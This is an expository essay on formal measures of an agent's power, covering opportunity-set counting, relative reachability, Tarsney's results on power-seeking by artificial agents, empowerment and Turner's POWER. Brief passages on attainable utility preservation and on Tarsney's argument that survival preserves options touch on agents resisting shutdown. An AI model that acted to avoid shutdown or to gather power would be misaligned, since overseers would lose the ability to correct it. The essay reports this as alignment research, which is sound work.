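# Measuring an agent's power by the goals it can attain

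## What a measure of power has to measure

An agent's power, in the broad sense, is its ability to bring about outcomes. Political theorists have long disagreed about who has power and how to recognise it. Game theorists, and later researchers on artificial agents, have tried to quantify it, so that one can say how much more power a person has in one situation than in another. Their measures fall into three families. Some capture the range of outcomes an agent can bring about, some average its success across many goals, and some estimate the effective number of goals it can attain. All of them require first deciding what the number represents and how to describe the agent's situation.

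### Power as an ability

The political theorist Steven Lukes, in a preface that Circus Bazaar published, describes power in its most minimal sense as the capacity of some source to produce effects, which covers both horse power and market power. On what philosophers call the dispositional view, a person has power whether or not they ever use it, just as an unbroken glass is fragile. Lukes wrote that power "is a potentiality, not an actuality" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power*, 2005). Vetter similarly notes in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that somebody who refrains from an action must have been able to perform it.

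*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) bases its measure on the dispositional view, describing power as "the ability to achieve a range of goals". In the paper's examples, money is power because it helps with many goals, and a physically restrained person has little power because restraint interferes with most goals.

If power is an ability, records of what an agent did or how often it got what it wanted are weak evidence of how much power it has. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) uses a distinction by the political philosopher Brian Barry, who called the probability of getting what you want without trying "luck", and the increase in that probability when you do try "decisiveness". If Mexico's interests coincide with those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico will see more outcomes that it likes. On Barry's account, this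 makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica but not more powerful. Keith Dowding developed the idea further, defining an actor's power as the probability that it gets what it wants by acting, when the world is held fixed and everyone else's preferences are varied.

Dowding held that capitalists get much of what they want through "systematic luck", because society happens to work in their favour without their having to act. Lukes and Haglund object that a lasting match between one group's interests and the outcomes is no accident, since unequal power keeps reproducing it. They add that every concept of power carries value judgements, including those offered as purely analytical. The dispute matters in practice for a formal measure based on the probability that an agent would attain a goal if it pursued that goal. This probability is high for anything the agent can bring about, and just as high for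 anything that would have happened anyway.

Much of political theory uses "power" more narrowly, to mean power over other people. Max Weber defined it as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. For Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that theorists disagree about how this relates to ability in general. Some treat power over others as one ability among many, the ability to impose one's will, while Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg hold that the two are different concepts and that nobody should try to merge them. Formal measures fit the first view. They treat another person's conduct as one more outcome, so a landlord's ability to make a tenant leave counts in the same way as the ability to repaint the hall. This leaves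 out the conflict between people. Lukes himself argued in 1974, before he changed his mind, that defining power as ability hides this conflict, and that the conflict is what makes power worth studying.

The measures are about power, not authority. Authority is a right to command, and a person can hold the right without the ability. A captain whose crew has mutinied still has the authority to set the ship's course but has lost the power to do so to the mutineers, who have no such authority.

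Parietti argues in *On the Concept of Power* that most definitions of power as ability reduce to a tautology: one has power if one can, and "can" just means having the power to. A formal model partly answers this objection. It takes a few elementary abilities as given, such as being able to press a certain button, and uses probabilities to derive larger ones from them, but it doesn't explain why the agent can press the button.

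### Game forms, policies and goals

The model is a game form. Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, defines this as a game with all information about the players' preferences removed, and credits the concept to Allan Gibbard, who introduced it in 1973. The rules of chess without the aim of winning would be a game form, since they specify which moves are legal and what position each move produces, but not what either player wants. A game form contains the right amount of information for measuring power, because the score should depend on what the agent could do, regardless of what it wants.

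Miller's game forms are tables that assign an outcome to every combination of strategies. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) uses a version that unfolds step by step. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, for example that a traveller is at York railway station at nine o'clock with forty pounds in her purse. An action is something she can do in that state, such as boarding a train or waiting. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ if she takes action a in state s. Boarding the train might lead to "in Leeds at ten" with probability 0.9 and to "stuck outside Leeds at ten" with probability 0.1.

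With several agents, the next state depends on what all of them do at once. To find the probabilities that one agent faces, one averages over the behaviour of the rest:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b),

where b runs over the others' possible actions and π(b | s) is the probability that they choose b. Say the traveller hails a taxi. If the driver accepts such a short fare with probability 0.8, and a taxi that does take her arrives in time with probability 0.95, then hailing gets her there in time with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. That figure is only as good as the assumption about the driver.

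The symbol π stands for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always take the first train north" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every junction. Measures of power need a policy that also depends on the goal, because they depend on what the traveller would do if she wanted to be in Leeds and if she wanted to be in London. Turner and colleagues assume the best possible policy for each goal, while Heitzig and Potham use a model of how people actually behave.

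A goal is a condition on the world and can be represented by the set of states in which it holds. "Be in Leeds by noon" is the set of all states in which the traveller is in Leeds and the clock has not passed twelve, whatever the weather and however much money she has left. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) also mentions goals that concern the path rather than a single moment on it, such as "eat an apple after finishing the coffee" and "never enter the room". It handles these by including in each state the history that led to it. "She never entered the room" then becomes a fact about the last state, but the list of states becomes much longer. A goal represented by a set of states is either met or not met. Turner and colleagues use reward functions, which assign a number to every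 state and so allow for degrees. The closest counterpart to a set of states is a reward function that assigns 1 to the states in the set and 0 to all others.

A goal is reachable from a state if the agent, behaving as the model assumes, has a probability above zero of attaining it. From York, the traveller can reach London but not the Moon. Even a one-in-ten-million chance makes a goal reachable, so reachability alone is a poor guide to power. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where the reader would pick the winning ticket under some policy, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win.

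Delay matters as well as probability. Many measures multiply the value of success by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step it takes, so success after t steps counts as γᵗ. If γ is 0.9 per hour, a slow train that is certain to reach Leeds in three hours counts as 0.9³ = 0.729. A fast train that gets there in one hour with probability 0.8, and otherwise never arrives, counts as 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The slow train scores slightly higher, but with a slightly smaller γ it would score lower. Heitzig and Potham discount because goals can become irrelevant with time. The discount is optional when the situation ends after a fixed number of steps, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow γ = 1.

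### Requirements that hold in every game

A measure of power is a rule that assigns a number to every state of every game form, given the goals and behaviour one assumes. The same formula has to cover the traveller in York, a voter in a committee and a chess position. A requirement on the measure, such as "one more attainable goal never lowers the score", must therefore hold in these cases and in every other case anyone can construct. This condition is so severe that a handful of plausible requirements can rule out every formula but one.

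For example, suppose an agent can secure with certainty any one of k outcomes, and call its score f(k). The score must increase with k, and scores must add when the agent faces two unconnected choices at once. If it can choose from k dishes at dinner and m films afterwards, there are km possible evenings, so f(km) = f(k) + f(m). For a single pair of values of k and m, many different scores would satisfy this equation.

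Now suppose it holds for every k and m. Choosing twice among three options gives 9 combinations, and choosing three times between two gives 8, so 2f(3) must exceed 3f(2), and f(3) must be more than 1.5 times f(2). Choosing five times among three options gives 243 combinations, and choosing eight times between two gives 256, so f(3) must be less than 1.6 times f(2). Longer sequences of choices narrow the ratio to the base-2 logarithm of 3, about 1.585. The same argument works for any other number of options, so the score must be a logarithm, and only its unit is left to choose.

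Heitzig and Potham argue in this style, with a longer list of requirements and with outcomes that need not be certain. Their "all" covers only game forms with finitely many states and no way back to an earlier state. The second restriction is milder than it sounds, because a traveller who returns to York at six o'clock is in a different state from the one she was in when she left at nine. Their six requirements for measuring how well an agent can attain one given goal fix only the general shape of the formula. Heitzig and Potham then pick the simplest formula of that shape, a choice they call pragmatic.

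Miller points out an advantage of generality in Gibbard's work. Gibbard wanted to show that every voting procedure for three or more alternatives that never rewards an insincere vote is dictatorial. He proved a result for all game forms, so he did not have to define exactly what counts as a voting procedure or an insincere vote. Likewise, if we state requirements on power for all game forms, we need not decide which situations are realistic. But this also exposes the requirements to more counterexamples. If a requirement implies something nobody believes about even one game form, however contrived, that is a reason to give up the requirement, and we may have to give up the formula too.

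### Three rooms

The running example uses three rooms. Each is a game form with a single agent, who starts in front of one or two buttons, presses one, and ends in outcome A, B or C. Each outcome is also a possible goal. The rooms could be drinks machines, for instance, with tea for A, coffee for B and soup for C.

| Room | Button | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
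| 1 | left | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | left | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | single | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

In a situation that lasts one step, these probabilities fully describe the agent's influence, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues identify such a state with its table. Discounting doesn't affect the comparison, since every outcome arrives after one step.

Room 1 seems to give the most control, room 2 less, and room 3 none. A person who wants A and presses the best button gets it for certain in room 1, three times out of four in room 2 and half the time in room 3. The same figures hold for a person who wants B, so the order does not depend on which of the two goals is more important. A measure that placed room 3 above room 1 would be hard to justify. Heitzig and Potham have a similar intuition that a choice between two certain outcomes should count for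 more than a choice between two coin tosses. Room 3 offers no choice at all, and an occupant who hoped for tea and got it was lucky in Barry's sense. The measures differ on whether that even chance should still earn the room some credit. They also differ on C, which no button produces. Adding an unreachable goal to the list changes the score under some measures but not others.

Counting possible outcomes cannot recover the order, because A and B are possible in every room and C in none, so the count is always two. An outcome is counted if its probability is above zero, however large that probability is and whichever button it belongs to. Counting buttons is hardly better, because it gives two, two and one. Rooms 1 and 2 tie, and adding a second button to room 3 that does the same thing as the first would make all three rooms tie.

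Watching what comes out of the machines does not help either. If the occupants press buttons at random, A and B each turn up half the time in all three rooms; in room 2 the probability of A is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.5. If an occupant of room 1 only ever wants tea, the record will show no coffee, even though the occupant could have got coffee at any time by pressing the other button.

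## Power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about

The first family of measures scores a position by what the agent could make happen from it, regardless of what the agent wants. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who chooses civil engineering. In one version, many other professions were open to her, and in another, engineering was her only option. A measure of range distinguishes the two versions because she could have become a teacher only in the first, whereas a measure based on the profession she ended up in would treat them alike.

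This approach is attractive because nobody has to list Jill's possible goals or decide how much each one matters, and her score stays the same when her goals change. It also suits agents whose goals are unknown. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that a measure of power should not depend on an agent's final goals if we want to use it to predict the agent's behaviour without knowing those goals.

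The economists who developed the simplest of these measures wrote about freedom rather than power. They had in mind what Braham (2004), in *Freedom, Power, and Success*, calls an opportunity concept of freedom, the counterpart of the dispositional view of power. For both, the formal problem is to determine which of two sets of things an agent could do or bring about is larger.

### Counting options

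An opportunity set is a list of options from which the agent can pick any one. The obvious measure is the length of the list. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms leave no alternative to it:

- Any two sets with a single option each offer equal freedom, because neither leaves anything to choose.
- A set of two different options offers more freedom than either option alone.
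- If some option belongs to neither of two sets, adding it to both doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

They also assume that the ranking is transitive, so if one set ties with a second and the second ties with a third, the first ties with the third.

A drinks menu shows why these axioms rank sets of options by size alone. By the first axiom, a menu with only coffee ties with a menu with only soup. By the third, adding tea to both preserves the tie, so tea and coffee tie with tea and soup. Similarly, tea alone ties with juice alone, so tea and soup tie with juice and soup. By transitivity, tea and coffee tie with juice and soup, although the two menus have no drink in common. Repeating the argument shows that all menus of equal length tie. The second axiom ranks tea and coffee above tea alone, and adding soup to both ranks three drinks above two. Repeating this step for longer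 menus shows that a longer menu always ranks above a shorter one.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting a "naive principle", and critics have challenged the axioms. Amartya Sen rejected the first because some options are worth less to a person than others. Another weakness is that the third axiom ignores how similar options are. A menu with only tea ranks equally with a menu with only coffee. If we add decaffeinated coffee to both, they still rank equally under the axiom, although tea and decaf offer more variety than two kinds of coffee.

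The inclusion ranking avoids these problems by making fewer comparisons. It ranks one set as offering more freedom than another only if the first contains every option in the second and at least one more. Foster shows that this is the right ranking for someone who has no idea what the agent will prefer. Suppose we call one menu at least as good as another only when its best option is at least as good under every possible preference. If the second menu has an option that the first lacks, some possible preference ranks that option highest, so the first menu fails the test. Only a menu that contains every option in the other passes. But this means we can no longer rank a menu of tea and coffee against one with only soup. Foster finds "severe incompleteness" in inclusion and "profound arbitrariness" in counting, and recommends using information about preferences, which a pure measure of range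 is meant to exclude.

### Reachable states

In a situation with many steps, the options can be the states that an agent could still reach. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, used this idea to discourage a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error to collect rewards, from doing needless damage along the way. They defined the reachability of state y from state x as

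R(x; y) = max_π E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 1, this is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach y. If nothing is left to chance, it is 1 for reachable states and 0 for all others, and adding it up over every y simply counts the reachable states.

Earlier methods had penalised an agent for making it impossible to return to its starting state. That penalty reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead compared the current state s with a baseline state b, such as the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. They called the average loss relative reachability:

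d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states.

In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, a box on a small grid blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good, and a slightly longer one pushes it to the right. Neither route lets the agent restore the exact starting state, because even if it pushes the box back from the right, the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box. The older penalty was therefore the same for both routes and failed to prevent the damage, whichever baseline the researchers used. Relative reachability penalises the corner more heavily, because a box in the corner makes all states with the box elsewhere unreachable. Combined with a baseline that represents what would have happened without the agent's last action, it removed the incentive to do the damage. The grids are tiny, and the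 researchers present them as a proof of concept.

To apply the formula to the three rooms, we leave out the discount, treat A, B and C as the only states and use room 1 as the baseline. Room 2 then has a loss of (0.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3, or about 0.17, and room 3 has a loss of (0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/3, or about 0.33, which ranks the rooms correctly. But the formula counts only losses, so it leaves out any states that the agent makes newly reachable. It also averages the agent's best chance of reaching each state, which treats every state as a possible goal and makes the formula similar to the measures of average success.

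### Comparing sets of lotteries

An occupant of room 2 can choose only a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes, so she cannot simply pick tea. Tarsney extends inclusion to such cases by comparing sets of lotteries. The agent faces a decision tree, a diagram that branches at the agent's choices and at chance events, with each path ending in one of finitely many outcomes. Each policy for the tree produces one lottery.

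An occupant of room 1 can give A any probability from 0 to 1 by using a suitably biased coin to choose between the buttons. In room 2 the range is 0.25 to 0.75, and in room 3 the only possible probability is 0.5. Each range contains the next, so ranking the rooms by inclusion gives the expected order without a list of goals.

Tarsney defines four versions of "more power" and asks how each relates to the choices of a random agent. This agent's utility function, which gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, is drawn at random. The agent always picks the lottery with the highest expected utility and chooses at random if two options tie. Tarsney assumes only that the distribution of utility functions treats all outcomes alike, gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, and almost never produces an agent that values all outcomes equally.

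| Version | The first position gives more power than the second if | Probability that a random agent picks the first |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery the second does, and more | above one half |
| Interiority | all the second's lotteries lie strictly inside its own set | 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | at least one half |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | above one half |

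The result for inclusion has a short proof. No agent prefers the smaller set, because every lottery in it is also in the larger one. Some agents strictly prefer the larger set, because a randomly drawn utility function has a positive probability of ranking one of the added lotteries above all the old ones.

Interiority is a stricter condition. A lottery lies strictly inside a set if the set also contains every lottery close to it, whichever outcomes gain or lose a little probability. An agent in the stronger position can therefore always shift some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, so it does strictly better whatever it wants. Tarsney suggests that an all-purpose resource such as money might increase power in this sense. But interiority cannot rank the three rooms. No button produces C, so no occupant can give C any probability, and no room has a lottery strictly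 inside its set. Even a machine that served tea, coffee or soup on demand would not rank above room 3, because a lottery that gives soup no chance lies on the edge of the set of all lotteries.

The permuted versions can compare positions that involve different outcomes. Permuted inclusion ranks a choice between tea and coffee above a machine that serves only soup, which ordinary inclusion cannot do, because relabelling soup as tea puts the second set inside the first. Where the agent can have every outcome on its list for certain, permuted inclusion agrees with counting, since a shorter list always fits into a longer one after relabelling. It also extends the counting rule to lotteries, but some positions remain unranked. None of the four versions ranks a machine that always serves tea against room 2, because the machine offers no choice and room 2 offers no certainty.

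Relabelling outcomes also weakens the link between power and what agents choose. In Tarsney's example, one position gives outcomes A, B and C the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). A second position offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping A and B turns the first position's only lottery into one of the second's two, so the second position gives more power by permuted inclusion. Yet agents that prefer A to B take the first position, those that prefer B to A take the second, and the two groups are equally common.

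With permuted interiority, the more powerful position regains its advantage, although some agents still decline it. Tarsney's example of such an agent uses a choice between two certain outcomes. The lotteries over these outcomes form a line, which has no interior, but a different example supports the claim. Suppose one position offers only the lottery that gives outcomes A, B and C probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), while the other offers all lotteries close to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). Swapping A and C moves the first position's lottery into the interior of the second position's set, but an agent that cares only about A still chooses the first position.

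The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has objected that if we define power as an ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, the claim that power is useful becomes trivial and uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that the proofs of these results are elementary but replies that the definitions still cover cases people care about. A dead agent has only one lottery available, and if it could have had the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival is at least as good by inclusion and usually better. Free information never shrinks the set of available lotteries, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. But real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others, and then inclusion and interiority don't apply.

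Tarsney proves that no definition of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are three outcomes and two positions. In the first position, the agent eliminates one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/2. In the second, it picks a favourite, which it gets with probability 3/5, while the others have probability 1/5 each. An agent that is happy with any outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 4/5 from the second. An agent that wants only one particular outcome gets 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. If most agents are easy to please, they tend to choose the first position, and if most are hard to please, the second. If we don't know the agents' goals, we can't tell which kind is more common, but scoring both positions requires assuming an answer.

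### Empowerment

Empowerment is such a number. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a quantity that would be useful to any animal or robot, whatever its body and surroundings. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, as social status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. Players of the board game Othello had similarly learned to value mobility, the number of moves open to a player. But counting moves has the same weakness as counting the buttons in the three rooms.

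Klyubin and colleagues solved this by treating action as communication. The more an observer of the outcome can learn about the action, the more influence the action has on the outcome. For example, the occupant of a room might want to send a message to a friend who sees only the drink that comes out. In room 1 they can agree that tea means yes and coffee means no, and the message always gets through. In room 2 the message arrives wrong a quarter of the time, and in room 3 the friend learns nothing from the drink.

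Mutual information measures how much the observer learns. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. If the agent takes action a with probability p(a), then the outcome s′ has the overall probability q(s′) = Σ_a p(a) · P(s′ | s, a), and the mutual information is

I(A; S′) = Σ_a p(a) Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · log₂ [P(s′ | s, a) / q(s′)].

The fraction compares how likely the outcome is after this action with how likely it is overall. If the action makes no difference, the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

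Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action. If an occupant of room 1 presses the left button nine times out of ten, her friend expects tea and learns little from seeing it, and the mutual information is only 0.47 bits. To measure what the room permits rather than what this occupant does, Klyubin and colleagues take the maximum over all ways of distributing probability among the actions. The result is the channel capacity, and it is the agent's empowerment in state s:

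𝔈(s) = max_p I(A; S′).

In all three rooms pressing each available button equally often achieves the maximum, and A and B then each have an overall probability of 0.5. The empowerment figures are:

- Room 1: log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit.
- Room 2: 0.75 · log₂(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 · log₂(0.25/0.5) = 0.439 − 0.25, or about 0.19 bits.
- Room 3: log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits.

Empowerment thus distinguishes between rooms that each have two possible outcomes. Adding a duplicate button to room 3 would leave its empowerment at 0. Adding soup to the list of outcomes also has no effect, since an outcome with probability 0 adds nothing to the sum.

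Room 2 scores far below the halfway mark even though its success rate of 75 per cent is halfway between those of the other rooms. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome before the observer knows the action, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With both buttons equally likely, the first term is 1 bit in every room. The second term is zero in room 1, but it is 0.81 bits in room 2, because an observer who knows that the occupant pressed left still faces a 75 to 25 gamble. The occupant cannot reduce the second term by favouring one button, since both are equally noisy, and doing so would reduce the first term. Even a little noise greatly reduces empowerment. If each button in room 2 failed one time in ten instead of one in four, empowerment would still be only 0.53 bits.

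As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, channel capacity has a practical meaning only for repeated use. Over a very long series of presses, the occupant of room 2 could send her friend about 19 reliable yes-or-no answers per hundred presses, using enough repetition for the friend to correct the errors. Such a code is no use to someone who wants one cup of tea, for whom the relevant number is 0.75.

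When an agent can bring about any of k outcomes with certainty, its empowerment is log₂ k, the maximum for any situation with k outcomes. Empowerment therefore agrees with counting outcomes in the cases where counting makes sense. In one-step situations it is also consistent with inclusion, because extra lotteries cannot lower the maximum, and with permuted inclusion, because relabelling outcomes leaves the formula unchanged. Unlike Tarsney's relations, it also ranks the pairs that those relations leave open. In the counterexample to every complete ranking, empowerment is about 0.58 bits in the position where the agent eliminates an outcome and about 0.21 bits in the one where it picks a favourite. Empowerment therefore favours the position that is better for agents that are easy to please, although its definition doesn't refer to preferences.

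### A scoring device, and what it scores

The distribution that achieves the maximum should not be read as advice. In room 1 it gives each button a probability of one half, but somebody who wants tea should press left every time. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the maximising behaviour as "a device for scoring the state", separate from any prediction of what the person will do. For robots programmed to seek empowerment, *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) likewise distinguishes the distribution that achieves the capacity from the one that governs the robot's actions. The robot uses the first to score each state, then heads for the states with high scores. Klyubin and colleagues sum up the resulting behaviour as keeping one's options open.

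For that purpose, each state needs its own score. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) contrasts this with a general version of empowerment that averages over the states of the world before taking the maximum. Suppose two switches, one at each end of a staircase, control the same light, which is on when both point the same way. If the far switch is equally likely to be up or down, putting the near one up turns the light on half the time, and so does putting it down, so the general version gives 0 bits. But for each position of the far switch, the near one determines whether the light is on, so empowerment is 1 bit in either state.

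The score also depends on which differences between outcomes count. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand or the right has the same result if one looks only at the book, but different results if one also considers how the hands feel. They count only what the agent's own sensors register, so an effect on a single neuron that a surgeon might notice but its owner never would adds nothing to the score. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) leaves the decision to the modeller, who chooses a "sensor" that picks out the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. Empowerment can therefore be measured without a list of goals, but someone still has to decide which parts of the outcome to include, and control over anything left out does not affect the score.

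### Several steps, with and without feedback

In the original definition, the agent fixes a sequence of n actions in advance, and empowerment is the capacity of the channel from that sequence to the sensor reading n steps later. Klyubin and colleagues tested this on an unlimited grid containing a signal source. At each of four steps, the agent could stay in place or move to one of the four neighbouring cells. There are 5⁴ = 625 such sequences, but they lead to only 41 different cells, so an agent that could sense its exact position would have an empowerment of log₂ 41, or about 5.36 bits.

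The agent's actual sensor was cruder and reported which of at most 20 nearby points had the strongest signal. An evolutionary algorithm arranged these points to maximize empowerment, minus a tiny penalty for each point used. For an agent that started at the source, the best arrangement gave 4.322 bits, which is log₂ 20, so the agent could produce any of 20 readings. For an agent that started 20 cells away in both directions, the best arrangement gave 2.807 bits, or log₂ 7. Both agents could move in the same ways, but four steps far from the source hardly change the direction to it, so the distant agent's moves produced fewer distinct readings.

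The original definition fixes every action in advance, so it understates the control of an agent that can watch and react. Suppose a drinks machine shuffles the labels on its two buttons at random, shows the new labels and then waits for a press. An occupant who chooses a button beforehand gets tea half the time, whichever button it is, so the definition gives 0 bits if the final reading is just the drink. But the occupant can get either drink by reading the labels before pressing.

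Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore let each action depend on everything that has happened so far, and they look at the whole sequence of states rather than only the last one. This creates a new difficulty. A man who puts up his umbrella whenever it rains produces a series of actions that reveals a lot about the weather, but he has no control over it. Ordinary mutual information doesn't distinguish influence from reaction. Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced, does so by adding up, step by step, what the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states already reveal:

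𝔈(s) = max Σ_t I(A₁, …, A_t ; S_t | S₀, …, S_{t−1}).

The maximum now runs over all policies that can depend on the past. The umbrella adds nothing, because it doesn't help predict what comes next once we know the past weather. For the drinks machine, the first term is 0 because the occupant cannot influence the shuffle, and the second is 1 bit because each button gives a known drink once the labels are visible.

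Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that this version is never lower than the original one. It can be much higher, because in a deterministic environment it equals the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories, and two routes to the same place count separately. On the grid, an agent that could sense its position would have 625 trajectories instead of 41 destinations, and its empowerment would rise from 5.36 to 9.29 bits. The extra bits are extra power only if the route matters to somebody, which the formula does not take into account.

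This is one reason Heitzig and Potham complain that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Empowerment can be high when the agent can't attain any goal it might have, and zero when the agent is certain to get what it wants. The machine that always serves tea has an empowerment of 0 bits, compared with 0.19 for room 2, because nothing its owner does changes the drink. If power is influence over outcomes, 0 is the correct value, but someone who wants tea would still choose the tea machine.

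## Power as average success across many goals

The machine that always serves tea suits an owner who wants tea but not one who wants coffee. The second family of measures accounts for both cases by scoring how well an agent could do from its position on each of many goals, then averaging the scores. The best-known member of this family is POWER, which Turner and colleagues write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday idea of power.

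### Reward functions and optimal value

Each goal in POWER is a reward function R, and the agent collects the number R(s) for each step it spends in state s. The optimal value of a state is the highest expected total that any policy can collect from it, with later rewards discounted:

V*_R(s) = max_π E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], where s₀ = s.

Suppose a traveller in York values each hour there at 0.4 and each hour in Leeds, one hour away, at 0.9. If γ is 0.9 and the trip is certain, her best policy is to go to Leeds and stay. It gives her 0.4 for the current hour and 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 8.1 for the rest, or 8.5 in total. Staying in York would give her only 4.

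Before developing POWER, Turner worked with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli on attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting an agent's side effects. It has the same purpose as relative reachability, but it uses optimal values where relative reachability uses the chance of reaching each state. As Turner explains on AXRP, a podcast that Daniel Filan hosts, the agent receives the reward for its task minus a penalty. In its simplest form, the penalty for taking action a in state s is the average over i of

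|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|,

where the index i runs over a set of randomly generated reward functions, and Q_i(s, a) is the best total the agent can collect on the i-th of them if it starts with action a.

In an experiment with a box and a corner, the penalty prevents the same damage as relative reachability did, although nobody has told the agent that boxes matter. Turner reports that in later, larger environments a single random reward function was enough. The penalty also applies to increases in ability, which relative reachability ignores. In another experiment, the agent will be switched off unless it intervenes. Staying on would leave it with greater abilities than doing nothing would, so at many penalty strengths it lets itself be switched off.

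Comparing each action with doing nothing can also have bad results. In an example Filan takes from later work by Krakovna, an agent opens the front door on a windy day. If it then does nothing, the wind will wreck the house. Closing the door would preserve abilities that the agent would otherwise lose, and the method penalises the agent for that difference.

Turner did not know at first why preserving an agent's ability to optimize random reward functions should protect anything people care about. He says he developed the theory of POWER to find out.

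### The formula

The obvious way to combine the goals is to choose a probability distribution D over reward functions and average the optimal value over it. Turner and colleagues found two faults in this average. It includes R(s), the reward for the current state, which the agent collects whatever it does next. It also grows without limit as the agent becomes more patient, because the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. Their definition corrects both:

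POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R∼D[V*_R(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the first term of the sum. The remaining weights, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), and the factor in front, (1 − γ)/γ, is the reciprocal of that total. POWER is therefore a weighted average of the rewards the agent can expect from the next step onwards, and if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER. For the traveller's single reward function, the formula subtracts the 0.4 for her present hour in York and gives (0.1/0.9) × (8.5 − 0.4) = 0.9, the value of an hour in Leeds.

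### The three rooms

To apply the formula to the rooms, we assume each outcome lasts forever, so the agent keeps collecting the same reward. The discount factor then cancels out, and a room's POWER is the average reward its occupant gets from pressing the best button. We average over the standard distribution, which draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

Call the rewards for A and B a and b. In room 1, the occupant picks whichever outcome has the higher reward. Two random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into three pieces with the same average length, so the smaller of the two rewards averages 1/3 and the larger 2/3. In room 2, the best button gives the larger reward with probability 0.75 and the smaller one otherwise. In room 3, the occupant gets the plain average of the two. The scores are:

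- Room 1: 2/3, or about 0.67.
- Room 2: 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 7/12, or about 0.58.
- Room 3: 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 1/2.

Outcome C has a reward too, but no occupant can collect it, so it doesn't affect the scores.

Room 3 scores 0.5 although its occupant has no influence over what the machine serves. She will like the result under some reward functions but not others, and the reward for any state averages 0.5 across the whole distribution, so the score doesn't measure her control. The tea machine scores 0.5 for the same reason, and so would a state of being dead, if the model included one. If rewards ranged from 1 to 2 instead, every room would score one point more.

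Only differences between scores are informative. The choice of buttons adds 0.167 to the baseline in room 1 and 0.083 in room 2, so room 2 is exactly halfway between the other two, which it is not under empowerment. Room 2 also ranks above the tea machine under POWER, because people who dislike tea lose more from the machine than tea lovers gain.

By the same reasoning about random points, an agent that can have any of k outcomes for certain scores k/(k + 1). A machine that served tea, coffee or soup on demand would score 0.75, and one with 99 drinks would score 0.99. Each extra option adds less than the last, and the score never exceeds 1. The scores of unconnected choices also can't be added together. For example, an evening with a choice of two dinners and then two films has four possible combinations. If each combination has an independent reward, the evening scores 0.8, although either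 choice alone would score 0.67.

### Continuity, maximum and reversible moves

The formula is undefined when γ is 0 or 1. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous in γ and that its rate of change is bounded, so it has a definite limit at each of these points. The limit at 0 depends only on the next state, and the limit at 1 depends only on the long-run average reward.

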